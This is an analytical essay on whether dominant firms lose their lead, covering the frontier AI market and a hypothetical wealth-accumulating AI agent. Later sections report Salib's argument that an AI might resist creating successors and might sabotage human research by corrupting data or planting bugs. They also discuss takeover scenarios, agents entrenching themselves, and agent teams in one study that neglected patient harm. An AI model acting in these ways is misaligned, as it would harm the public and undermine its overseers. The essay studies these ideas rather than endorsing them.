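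McNamara, Vaaler and Devers (2003), in *Same as it ever was*, found no lasting rise in instability across a broad sample of American businesses from 1978 to 1997. Performance and market positions became less stable until the late 1980s, but the trend then reversed, leaving markets about as dynamic as before. In a Danish study, *The search for hypercompetition*, Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2021) followed 266 firms from 1980 to 2017 and similarly found that unusually high returns lasted about as long at the end as at the beginning.

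The two sides may be describing different firms. Wiggins and Ruefli designed their method to pick out exceptional performers, and conditions could have become harder for those few without changing much for a typical business. The choice of dates also matters, since a study ending in the late 1980s would have shown a clear rise in instability. On balance, the evidence that exceptional profits are usually short-lived is much better than the evidence that they are becoming shorter-lived.

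This result may not apply to monopolies, because most of the thousands of firms in the sample never had one. Baaij, Greeven and Van Dalen (2004) looked only at computer companies large enough for Fortune's Global 500, in an industry known for rapid innovation. A relatively high proportion of them outperformed their competitors year after year. Choosing firms that were already very large partly guarantees that finding, but dominant firms are also very large, so these companies may resemble them more closely than the average firm does.

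None of these studies shows whether new technology ended the high profits. In *Measuring Creative Destruction* (2024), Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues tried to measure this directly for American public companies from 1997 to 2019. They used language models to summarize the technologies each company described in its annual reports, as well as other companies' recent patents. A company's exposure is high if valuable new patents closely resemble the technologies it sells or relies on.

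A company with exposure one standard deviation above the average could expect a decline in profit growth of about 11 percent after one year and 29 percent after five. Its revenue, market share and employment also suffered. Kodak was more exposed than about four-fifths of consumer-goods companies in the late 1990s, and even more exposed in the years before its bankruptcy. Tesla was less exposed than most carmakers, as expected for a company that was displacing others.

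These losses can come years before a company falls in any ranking. Cisco's share of the market for Ethernet switches, which connect computers in a network, fell from about 62 percent in 2013 to 55 percent in 2017, as competitors offered alternatives based more on software. A study of the top four firms would have shown no change. Rankings by size can therefore make displacement look later and more sudden than it is.

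But one firm's loss does not necessarily benefit the public. Kakhbod and colleagues found no link between an industry's average exposure and its later productivity growth. Exposure mainly widened the gap between the industry's winners and losers. Their measure misses unpatented inventions, such as new business models, and inventions by private companies, so it may understate the threat from startups.

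### Turnover and market power

The largest firms can hold a growing share of the economy even as individual firms among them are replaced. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax records to show that the largest 1 percent of American corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent by 2018. During that period, four-fifths of the top industrial firms of 1955 lost their places. *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (NBER, 2026) describes research that found a similar trend across ten advanced economies. In most of them, the top 1 percent of firms raised their share of sales from around 50 percent in the mid-twentieth century to between 70 and 80 percent by the 2010s.

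That doesn't prove market power grew. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales, and they point out that concentration can go with either more or less competition. For example, a few national chains may hold a much larger share of a country's sales than local shops once did and still compete harder in each town.

Markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, are a better sign of market power, though an imperfect one. The judges in Kodak's case weighed this gap. The IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024) reports that the average markup of American public companies rose from about 20 percent in 1980 to 60 percent. It argues that incumbents can charge more because fewer new firms put pressure on them.

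If so, markups should have risen most in the industries where new firms became scarcest. Albrecht and Decker did not find that pattern. Across several measures of markups and dynamism, they more often found that the two had risen together. Bessen and colleagues likewise found that leaders lost their places more often where markups were higher, so frequent turnover among leading firms does not indicate that prices are low.

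## How contestable the market for advanced AI is now

Since 2023, the lead in advanced AI has changed hands often and prices have fallen. The leading companies also spend sums that few others could raise, and they increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. The market isn't contestable in Baumol, Panzar and Willig's strict sense, because a newcomer can't recover what it spends on training a model that nobody wants, and an incumbent can change its prices in minutes. But it's still possible that no company will stay ahead for long.

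A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In late 2026, three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest ones that the public can use. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models, as do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. All these developers need specialized chips, which many rent from cloud companies, and their customers include thousands of businesses that build applications on their models. Competition differs a good deal between chips, cloud computing, models and applications.

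### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release in March 2023. The lead has changed much more often since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score per model. On that index, first place passed between OpenAI and Google four times from August 2025 to March 2026. Some of these changes were near ties. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro by less than one point, well within the margin of error.

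Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also took first place, on a different index, in June 2026, according to data collected by yaroslavvb (2026) in *How far behind is open-source AI?* By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall, with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's model was still better at software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

The lead in advanced AI changes often, but mostly among the same few companies. Each company releases a better model every few months, so whoever released one last often leads for a while. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all been in the leading group since 2023, so Bessen and colleagues' top-four measure would show few of these changes.

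The best American example of a new entrant is xAI, founded in 2023. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, scored about as well as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. So a newcomer could get close to the frontier in about two years, but only with an exceptionally rich backer.

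### How far behind the free models are

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anybody with suitable hardware can then run these open-weight models, modify them or sell access to them. The best ones come mostly from China. Open-weight models limit how long a company can be the only seller of a given level of ability.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, up from three in Epoch AI's earlier study of 2023 to 2025. The lag would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

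Other tests mostly give longer lags. In the table, the two results on particular skills from Epoch AI are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the British government's result comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The comparison of public and private tests is from *How far behind are open models?*

| What the test covers | Published | Lag in months |
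| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| Cyber skills (UK AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Tests whose questions are public | – | 4 to 6 |
| Tests whose questions are private | – | 8 to 10 |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests. Epoch AI gives this as one reason four months may be too low. It also points out that the leading companies don't always release their best models, and it can't score a model that nobody outside the company has tested. The true lag is therefore probably longer than half a year, which is still far shorter than the fifteen years it took half the leading firms to drop out in the fastest sample of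 the long-run data.

A lag measured in months can understate the gap in ability if the frontier speeds up. If the pace of progress doubles, a follower four months behind trails by as much as one eight months behind did before. In Yaroslavvb's figures for June 2026, for example, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had by then reached 60.

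Whether customers care about those nine points depends on the job. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the newest open-weight models could do many of the coding tasks that had raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. They also said nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's open-weight R1, which caused so much excitement in January 2025.

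In one emergency, a customer that lost access to the leading AI models had a good enough substitute available. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, government directives effectively barred defenders from using the best American models for cybersecurity. Hugging Face fought off the attack with open-weight Chinese models instead (Thompson 2026, *Autonomy and Innovation*).

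### Prices and the customers who stay

The price of using an AI model of a given ability has fallen sharply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that using a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost about $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Open-weight models now add to the pressure on prices. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model was about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2 and the cheapest about 90 percent cheaper.

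Many customers pay more for closed AI models even when switching is easy. In the marketplace that Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, yet handled around 80 percent of the text. Some customers chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and did better on tests. They may have worried about reliability or about sending data to a little-known supplier, and tests miss some of what makes a model useful. The price gap suggests some market power, though only a modest amount if the gap shrinks whenever a cheaper model proves good enough.

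### Copying the leader

Followers stay close partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gives the new model some of the stronger model's ability for much less than that ability cost to develop. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026).

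Nobody outside the Chinese AI companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since the official's government wants to restrict Chinese developers and the developers would rather take credit for their own research.

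How much followers rely on distillation affects how secure the leaders are. Distillation needs a leader to copy, so it can keep a follower a few months behind but can't by itself put the follower in front. It also requires access to the leader's model, which a company can prevent by keeping its strongest model for internal use. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. If the US government is right that followers rely heavily on distillation, stricter enforcement would make the lag longer, and the law would be protecting the incumbents.

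### Doing more with less computing

Algorithmic progress also helps followers. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) defines it as needing less computing power to reach the same ability. The computing power needed fell by a factor of three each year from 2012 to 2023, according to an older estimate. At that rate, a model that costs $900 million to train today would cost $300 million next year and $100 million the year after.

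The computing needed may fall much faster for a company that only wants to catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimated that it fell by a factor of between 16 and 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. The estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose makers seem to have used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less. Without those few models, the estimate would probably be closer to the older one.

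Comparisons of individual models also suggest that followers can nearly match leaders with much less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing to train as GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150.

The leaders also benefit from better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains in ability have come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, for example, that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet in Kaplan's data were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of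 training. Improvements in a later stage raised their scores on Anthropic's own index of abilities from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

Kaplan's figures are evidence both for and against the market being contestable. If 10²⁶ operations can produce a frontier model, a frontier training run costs less than outsiders had assumed, and more companies could afford one. But they would need to know how to train models as efficiently as Anthropic does to get as much from the money. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kodak's rivals could buy a sensor from a catalogue, but nobody sells Anthropic's training methods, and a company that hires its researchers gets only part of those methods.

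Some improvements also favor whoever has the most computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A small developer could read about such a technique and gain little from it.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

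Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Much of this money goes to serving customers, so the totals overstate what a newcomer would need to spend to train a first model.

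A company may need to keep increasing its research budget to stay near the top, even as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a company with a constant budget could do three times as much research next year, while a competitor that also quadrupled its budget could do twelve times as much. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

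Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, so there is plenty for others to rent. It also thinks the top labs' share could become much larger within a few years. If it does, a newcomer would have to bid chips away from them, and an incumbent with profits to protect would have a reason to bid high, according to Gilbert and Newbery's argument about pre-emption.

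### Models that help to build their successors

The most worrying form of entrenchment would be a self-reinforcing lead. A company with the best model can use it for research before competitors have anything comparable, build a better model sooner, and repeat the process. Competitors might then fall further behind every year, however good their staff were.

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress the next month, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute,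 according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

Both reports can be accurate. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74 percent of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. If checking the AI's work took up some of the time saved, any speed-up could be hard to see. One company may also be further along than the other, and Google DeepMind's position has shifted. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

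METR, an independent evaluator, found a larger effect at Anthropic. It concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it to avoid giving away information that could "accelerate other AI developers", so at least Anthropic thinks its know-how is worth protecting.

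METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing for experiments. He uses a simple model, in which

research progress = labor^0.55 × computing^0.45,

with AI's work counted as labor. Doubling the labor alone raises progress by 46 percent. Doubling the computing alone raises it by 37 percent, and doubling both doubles it. In this model AI researchers are no substitute for chips, so a leader can't run away from its rivals on software alone. On the other hand, a rival needs both to keep up.

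OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for each human workday in its research organization. But it names computing as another limit on progress and says people still choose the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed somebody to intervene. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or more than $150,000 in a working year. An outside startup has to pay those prices and wait for a model's release, while OpenAI can run its models at cost and use them before they are released.

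A lead in AI may help a company extend that lead a little, but this hasn't yet put one company well ahead of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic were two points apart in September, after months in which both used AI heavily for research. Better evidence will be hard to get while it depends on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", as *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts it.

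### How many developers the market can support

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra gave the standard economic argument for concentration in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They described competition among model developers as fierce, but expected pressure toward fewer firms because a frontier model is very expensive to develop and cheap to copy onto more machines. The company with the most customers can therefore spread its development costs most thinly. They also worried about vertical integration, in which a company that controls chips, cloud services or a popular product favors its own model.

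The number of frontier developers that can survive depends on whether revenue or costs grow faster. If customers pay enough to cover $200 billion a year of development and each developer has to spend $40 billion, the market can support five. If the necessary spending then quadruples to $160 billion while the available revenue doubles to $400 billion, it can support two. The threat of new products that Schumpeter described could still restrain those two, but few companies would be left to develop such products.

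Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks a financial crash could bring about the same result sooner. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like those of the railroad era could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The danger is real because Google and Meta have large advertising profits, while a developer that depends on investors could run out of money within months and have to sell itself. But a bust also leaves cheap equipment behind. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, internet companies benefited from fiber-optic cable that bankrupt firms had laid. Newcomers might benefit from data centers in the same way, if the dominant firms didn't buy those too.

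Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, is more optimistic about newcomers. He argues that incentives favor attackers over defenders in cybersecurity, and that the same dynamic will limit incumbents and help startups in the long run. An attacker, like a startup, can let AI agents run freely because it has little to lose if they go wrong, whereas a defender, like an established company, has working systems to protect. This resembles Bresnahan and colleagues' account of shared reputations, since a bank that lets an agent make mistakes puts its whole business at risk. Thompson's argument is a good reason to expect new companies among AI's users, but a weaker reason to expect them among the developers of frontier models, where a startup needs billions of dollars before it can take any risks.

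### Chips, cloud, models and applications

The leading companies in AI chips appear entrenched. Nvidia designs most of the chips AI developers use, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia has some competition from Google and Amazon, which have designed their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses both. But Google and Amazon are among the richest companies in the world, and they need advanced chip factories too. American export controls also limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, so part of the barrier to competition is legal.

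The evidence on whether cloud computing is contestable is mixed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have most of the market, and each has invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can profit even if a young company comes to lead in AI models. But demand for AI has grown so fast that specialists such as CoreWeave have built large businesses renting out chips.

Any single AI model's lead erodes within months, and exclusive control of a given ability lasts perhaps six months to a year. The small group of leading developers has been much more stable. Their spending and private know-how make it harder for others to join them, and a follower that relies on distillation needs them to keep releasing their best models.

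Market power has eroded most in applications. A company that builds a legal assistant or a coding tool on one model can often switch to another with modest changes, and each fall in model prices makes it cheaper for a competitor to start. The main threat to these companies is their suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their own coding agents and assistants, and they also set the prices that rival application companies pay for their models.

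## Whether an AI agent's position would erode in the same way

The companies that develop AI models keep overtaking one another, but that doesn't settle what would happen to an AI agent that uses such models to get rich. Suppose one agent runs as thousands of copies. It trades, lends, designs products and manages staff through ordinary companies whose shares belong to its owner. It breaks no law and reinvests nearly everything it earns. Some of the forces that weakened IBM, Kodak and Nokia would also affect this agent, but others might not.

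The extreme outcome is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, a lead in technology and other things that is sufficient for an actor "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom thought a single AI project might get that far ahead. The obvious route is military, but Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether economic growth alone could be enough. It deals mainly with countries, discusses companies more briefly, and describes its conclusions as tentative. An agent could dominate several markets with far less power than this, so the causes of erosion matter even to readers who find world domination far-fetched.

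### A successor with other aims

The replacement effect discourages a monopolist from introducing a new product, because that product would destroy profits the old one already earns. An AI agent that simply wants resources would face the same effect wherever it is the monopolist, since it would still gain less from the change than a newcomer would. This holds even though the agent can close a profitable business as soon as a better one appears, without resistance from managers attached to the old one. The agent escapes the effect only to the extent that its wealth is in things a new product doesn't destroy, such as land or small stakes in many markets.

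An AI agent may have a stronger reason to hold back a new product if that product would replace the agent itself. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to build a better AI has the same reasons to fear the result as people do. ("Fear" here is shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.) Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable one. If it rewards the new AI only for the clips the new AI makes, it has created a stronger competitor for metal. It could instead give both systems a shared score, but training can still give them different aims. The old AI may have learned to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards, while the new one may find that casting works better. The new AI then makes more paper clips, but wastes metal by the old one's standards.

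Salib cites an experiment in which this kind of drift occurred. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a game where keys were scarce, then moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests. It kept collecting all the keys, though it had been rewarded only for opening chests.

Whether an AI would refuse to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognizing that a better AI might not share its aims, building a better AI, and making sure the better AI keeps those aims. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, since most people can understand the danger, few can advance machine learning, and nobody knows how to make sure a better AI keeps the same aims. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore not improve itself until it had solved that last problem.

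*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* takes the opposite view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib's exceptions bring the two views closer. Running the same system on faster hardware carries relatively little risk to its aims, and an AI that has learned to pass on its aims has no reason to delay improving itself. The agent may also have no choice. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models already do a good deal of the work on their successors because people direct them to, and an owner who wants a higher return can replace the agent with a newer model regardless of the effect on the agent's aims.

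If the agent holds back, less cautious rivals can overtake it unless it can stop them. Salib suggests that a few advanced AIs might cooperate to slow human research by corrupting data or planting bugs. A law-abiding agent couldn't do that, but it could buy up scarce chips, hire the best researchers and campaign for strict rules on new models. An ordinary monopolist will pay to keep a rival out to protect its profit. An agent that expects a successor to undo everything it is working toward would pay more. Fear of a successor could therefore slow the agent's own progress and still help it keep its dominant position for longer.

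### Copies that share an aim

IBM's mainframe managers had good reasons to interfere with its personal computer business. Copies of one agent, all with the same aim, would have no careers or divisions to defend. This removes only part of the problem, because a diseconomy of scope can also come from customers, who judge both of a firm's businesses by one reputation however well its staff get along. The agent's best response is to trade under separate company names, which works until customers find out who is behind them.

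Copies of an AI may not share an aim. If an AI's goal is to maximize the amount of metal it bends, an exact copy's goal is to maximize the amount the copy bends, so the two compete for metal. Salib thinks such goals, which are about an AI's own actions, are likely to be the default, because training usually rewards a system for what that system does.

Even agents that cooperate can work badly together. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a given test ran on the same Anthropic model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average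 cost to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to more than $1,400. The agents had to choose how much of one goal to give up for the other.

The teams' programs saved more money but missed more patients than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's general ability did not predict how a team would behave.

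Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the job, and when they noticed a harmful result they often ignored it or explained it away. Letting them talk in a group chat or review each other's work did not reliably help. The best results came from combining a written safety specification with one agent that had the authority to fix any part of the program.

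Srinivasan and colleagues found that identical agents can fail together at something each would do alone, but this is weak evidence that an agent's business would decay. The teams neglected the patients and looked after the budget, so an agent with this flaw might harm outsiders without losing any money. The flaw also took little to fix. It casts more doubt on the assumption that the agent breaks no law, because if each copy looks after its own task, there may be no copy checking whether the business as a whole is legal.

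### Secrets without staff

Dominant firms lose knowledge when people leave to start a competitor, as the founders of Conner Peripherals did in disk drives. An AI agent wouldn't lose knowledge this way, because its copies don't resign. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AIs do the sensitive work, because no employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join an all-AI staff. Forethought adds that a company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more reliably refuse sales that would give its methods away.

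Rivals can also learn from a company's products. A customer who buys a robot can take it apart, and a rival can distill a model whose answers are for sale. In Forethought's view, even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build. The announcement included a graph of how performance rose with the computing used to produce an answer. *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* (2026) points out that the best open-weight model in March 2026 was nearly as good as the best proprietary model of December 2025, and concludes that nobody will monopolize AI.

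Open models give a rival general ability, but not what the agent has learned from running particular businesses, such as which customers pay late or which designs failed. That knowledge is more like the software Walmart writes for its own use, which competitors can't buy. Experience also helped American manufacturers founded between 1880 and 1920 stay ahead of younger firms. If the agent sells only finished services, it can keep most of what it learns to itself.

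Secrecy would limit an agent's profits, though, because the most profitable uses of advanced AI will probably need other people's factories, workers and materials. Forethought gives the example of an American AI that instructs workers in a German factory on how to build better robots. The AI's owner collects a fee, but the robots and the people who now know how to make them are in Germany. If several AIs compete for the work, the factory's owner may keep most of the gain. An agent that turns down such deals protects its methods but grows more slowly and leaves the business to others.

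### What a challenger would need to buy

Kodak's challengers bought their sensors from chip makers that Kodak didn't control. A challenger to the agent can download a good model, but it also needs computing power, money and some way to act in the physical world.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) are fairly optimistic about new developers of AI. They argue that companies now compete to build the best virtual environments, in which models learn by doing, rather than to collect the most training data. An incumbent's data would then be a weaker barrier to entry than many people assume. They also think a little market power might be good for the industry, because the hope of profit encourages innovation. Their argument applies only partly to agents, since an agent that already runs thousands of real businesses may get practice that a simulated business can't provide.

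Computing power is a more serious barrier. In Forethought's account of how one company might outgrow the world, the company gets a brief lead in AI and uses it to buy most of the world's AI computing power. It can outbid others because investors prefer it and because its better methods get more out of each chip.

The next step is much harder, because production also needs buildings and machines. Forethought puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. It generously supposes that the company gets $1 trillion of this and has nine months before a rival catches up. To overtake everyone else in that time, the company's machines would have to build more machines fast enough to double its stock every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated that the stock would take about a year to double in the period just after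 AI can do all human work. At that rate the company would end up with only $1.7 trillion. Forethought therefore bet against the scenario, but it later added that doubling might be fast enough if the AI had first greatly improved its own software.

That is reassuring about the whole world economy but much less so about any one market. An agent could dominate marine insurance or chip design with a tiny fraction of $400 trillion.

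### A presence in every field

Many dominant firms lost to companies outside their industry. Nokia's phones lost to a computer maker and a search company, and Kodak's film lost to the semiconductor industry. An agent that can learn any trade may already be working in the field that the next challenger would come from. In *Fund UberTool?* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson imagined an extreme case, a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself. It continues until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries.

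Entering a new field has often not been enough for a company to keep its dominant position. Kodak sold more digital cameras in the United States than anyone else in 2004, and IBM created the standard for personal computers. Breadth is also less of an advantage if rivals have it too. If one agent can learn the insurance business in a week, so can another, and unusually high profits will attract it. Markets might therefore be more contestable in an economy full of general-purpose agents than they are today.

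Owning part of many industries protects the agent's total wealth. A firm that owned both the leading film brand and the leading camera phone would have lost little when people stopped buying film. If the agent owns a twentieth of every industry, a new technology in one of them shifts its profits without reducing them much. To displace the agent, a rival would have to become better at most things, so the agent's future depends heavily on whether it can stay ahead of all other AIs in general ability.

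### Can one AI leave the others behind?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects a long argument between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, including Hanson's UberTool essays. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast.) Yudkowsky thought a single AI might grow from weak and unnoticed to unbeatable within weeks, mostly by its own efforts. Hanson expected AI to improve quickly across a whole industry of developers who bought from and copied one another.

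Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used any of them. If a head start in self-improving tools could let a small group get ahead of the rest of the world, Engelbart's team should have had a chance. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

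Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had improved too small a part of the process. Suppose a group makes 1 percent of the progress it relies on and gets the rest from outside. If it becomes 50 percent more productive, its progress speeds up by 0.5 percent. If it made half of that progress itself, the gain would be 25 percent. An AI that wrote its own software, and later designed its own chips and factories, would do more and more of the work itself. Yudkowsky thought races between such systems would be unstable. He gave the example of simulated researchers who think ten thousand times as fast as people, for whom a lead of fifty minutes equals almost a year of work.

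Hanson saw this as another dream of autarky, or self-sufficiency. He wrote that futurists imagine colonies in space, although colonies under the sea would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build those. Small groups that work alone are becoming more capable, he argued, but so are small groups that trade, and the groups that trade remain far ahead. He listed things that keep competitors close, including leaks, shared standards, dependence on each other's products and antitrust. He also listed things that drive them apart, such as past wins that make the next win easier. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. They disagreed mostly about which items would matter most for AI.

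Hanson also doubted that a few brilliant ideas could be enough. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, which he thought would still be nowhere near enough.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly wrong about how AI would develop. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, which is roughly how developers now start training a language model. Yudkowsky was equally dismissive of neural networks, which all these models use. Hanson did say that an AI would need to inherit much of what humanity already knows, and training on human writing provides that. The market has also looked more like Hanson's prediction so far, with several developers close together and learning from each other. On Yudkowsky's reasoning, that could change as the leading developer's AI does more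 of the developer's research. The steep rise in Claude's estimated share of this work at Anthropic is therefore a better reason for concern than any model's test score.

AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that one project could win even if progress is gradual. It acknowledges that the Industrial Revolution is an awkward precedent, because it concentrated a great deal of power in a few advanced nations, but there were always several of them and they kept each other in check.

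Forethought has a separate argument based on growth. Once AI can do all kinds of work, an economy can use its output to make more workers as well as more machines, so growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. Forethought represents this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. Take k as 0.01, and let the leader start with an output of 2 and the follower with 1. The leader is three times as large after 25 years and six times as large after 40. If both had grown at the same steady rate, it would still be only twice as large.

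Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade with each other grow as one large economy. The leader then needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought doesn't consider that absurd for a country, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. But the country would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which would take a large, well-coordinated effort. Forethought thinks a single company is less likely to succeed, though still "strikingly plausible". It also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

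### If the rivals shrink

Skeptics usually assume that somebody will eventually displace a leader. This is true if the chance of displacement stays the same each year, but it can be false if the leader's success weakens its rivals. The example below uses invented numbers to show the difference.

Suppose rivals have a 5 percent chance per year of displacing the agent, which is close to the fastest rate in the long-run data on large firms. If that chance never changes, they are certain to succeed in the end, after 20 years on average. Now suppose that the rivals' share of the world's research capacity shrinks continuously at a rate of g per year, and that their chance of success shrinks with it. After t years, the yearly chance is 0.05e^(−gt). Added up over all future years, this comes to 0.05/g, and the probability that nobody ever displaces the agent is

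exp(−0.05 / g).

| Rate at which rivals' share shrinks | Agent still dominant after 20 years | After 100 years | Forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 5% a year | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| 20% a year | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 50% a year | 90% | 90% | 90% |

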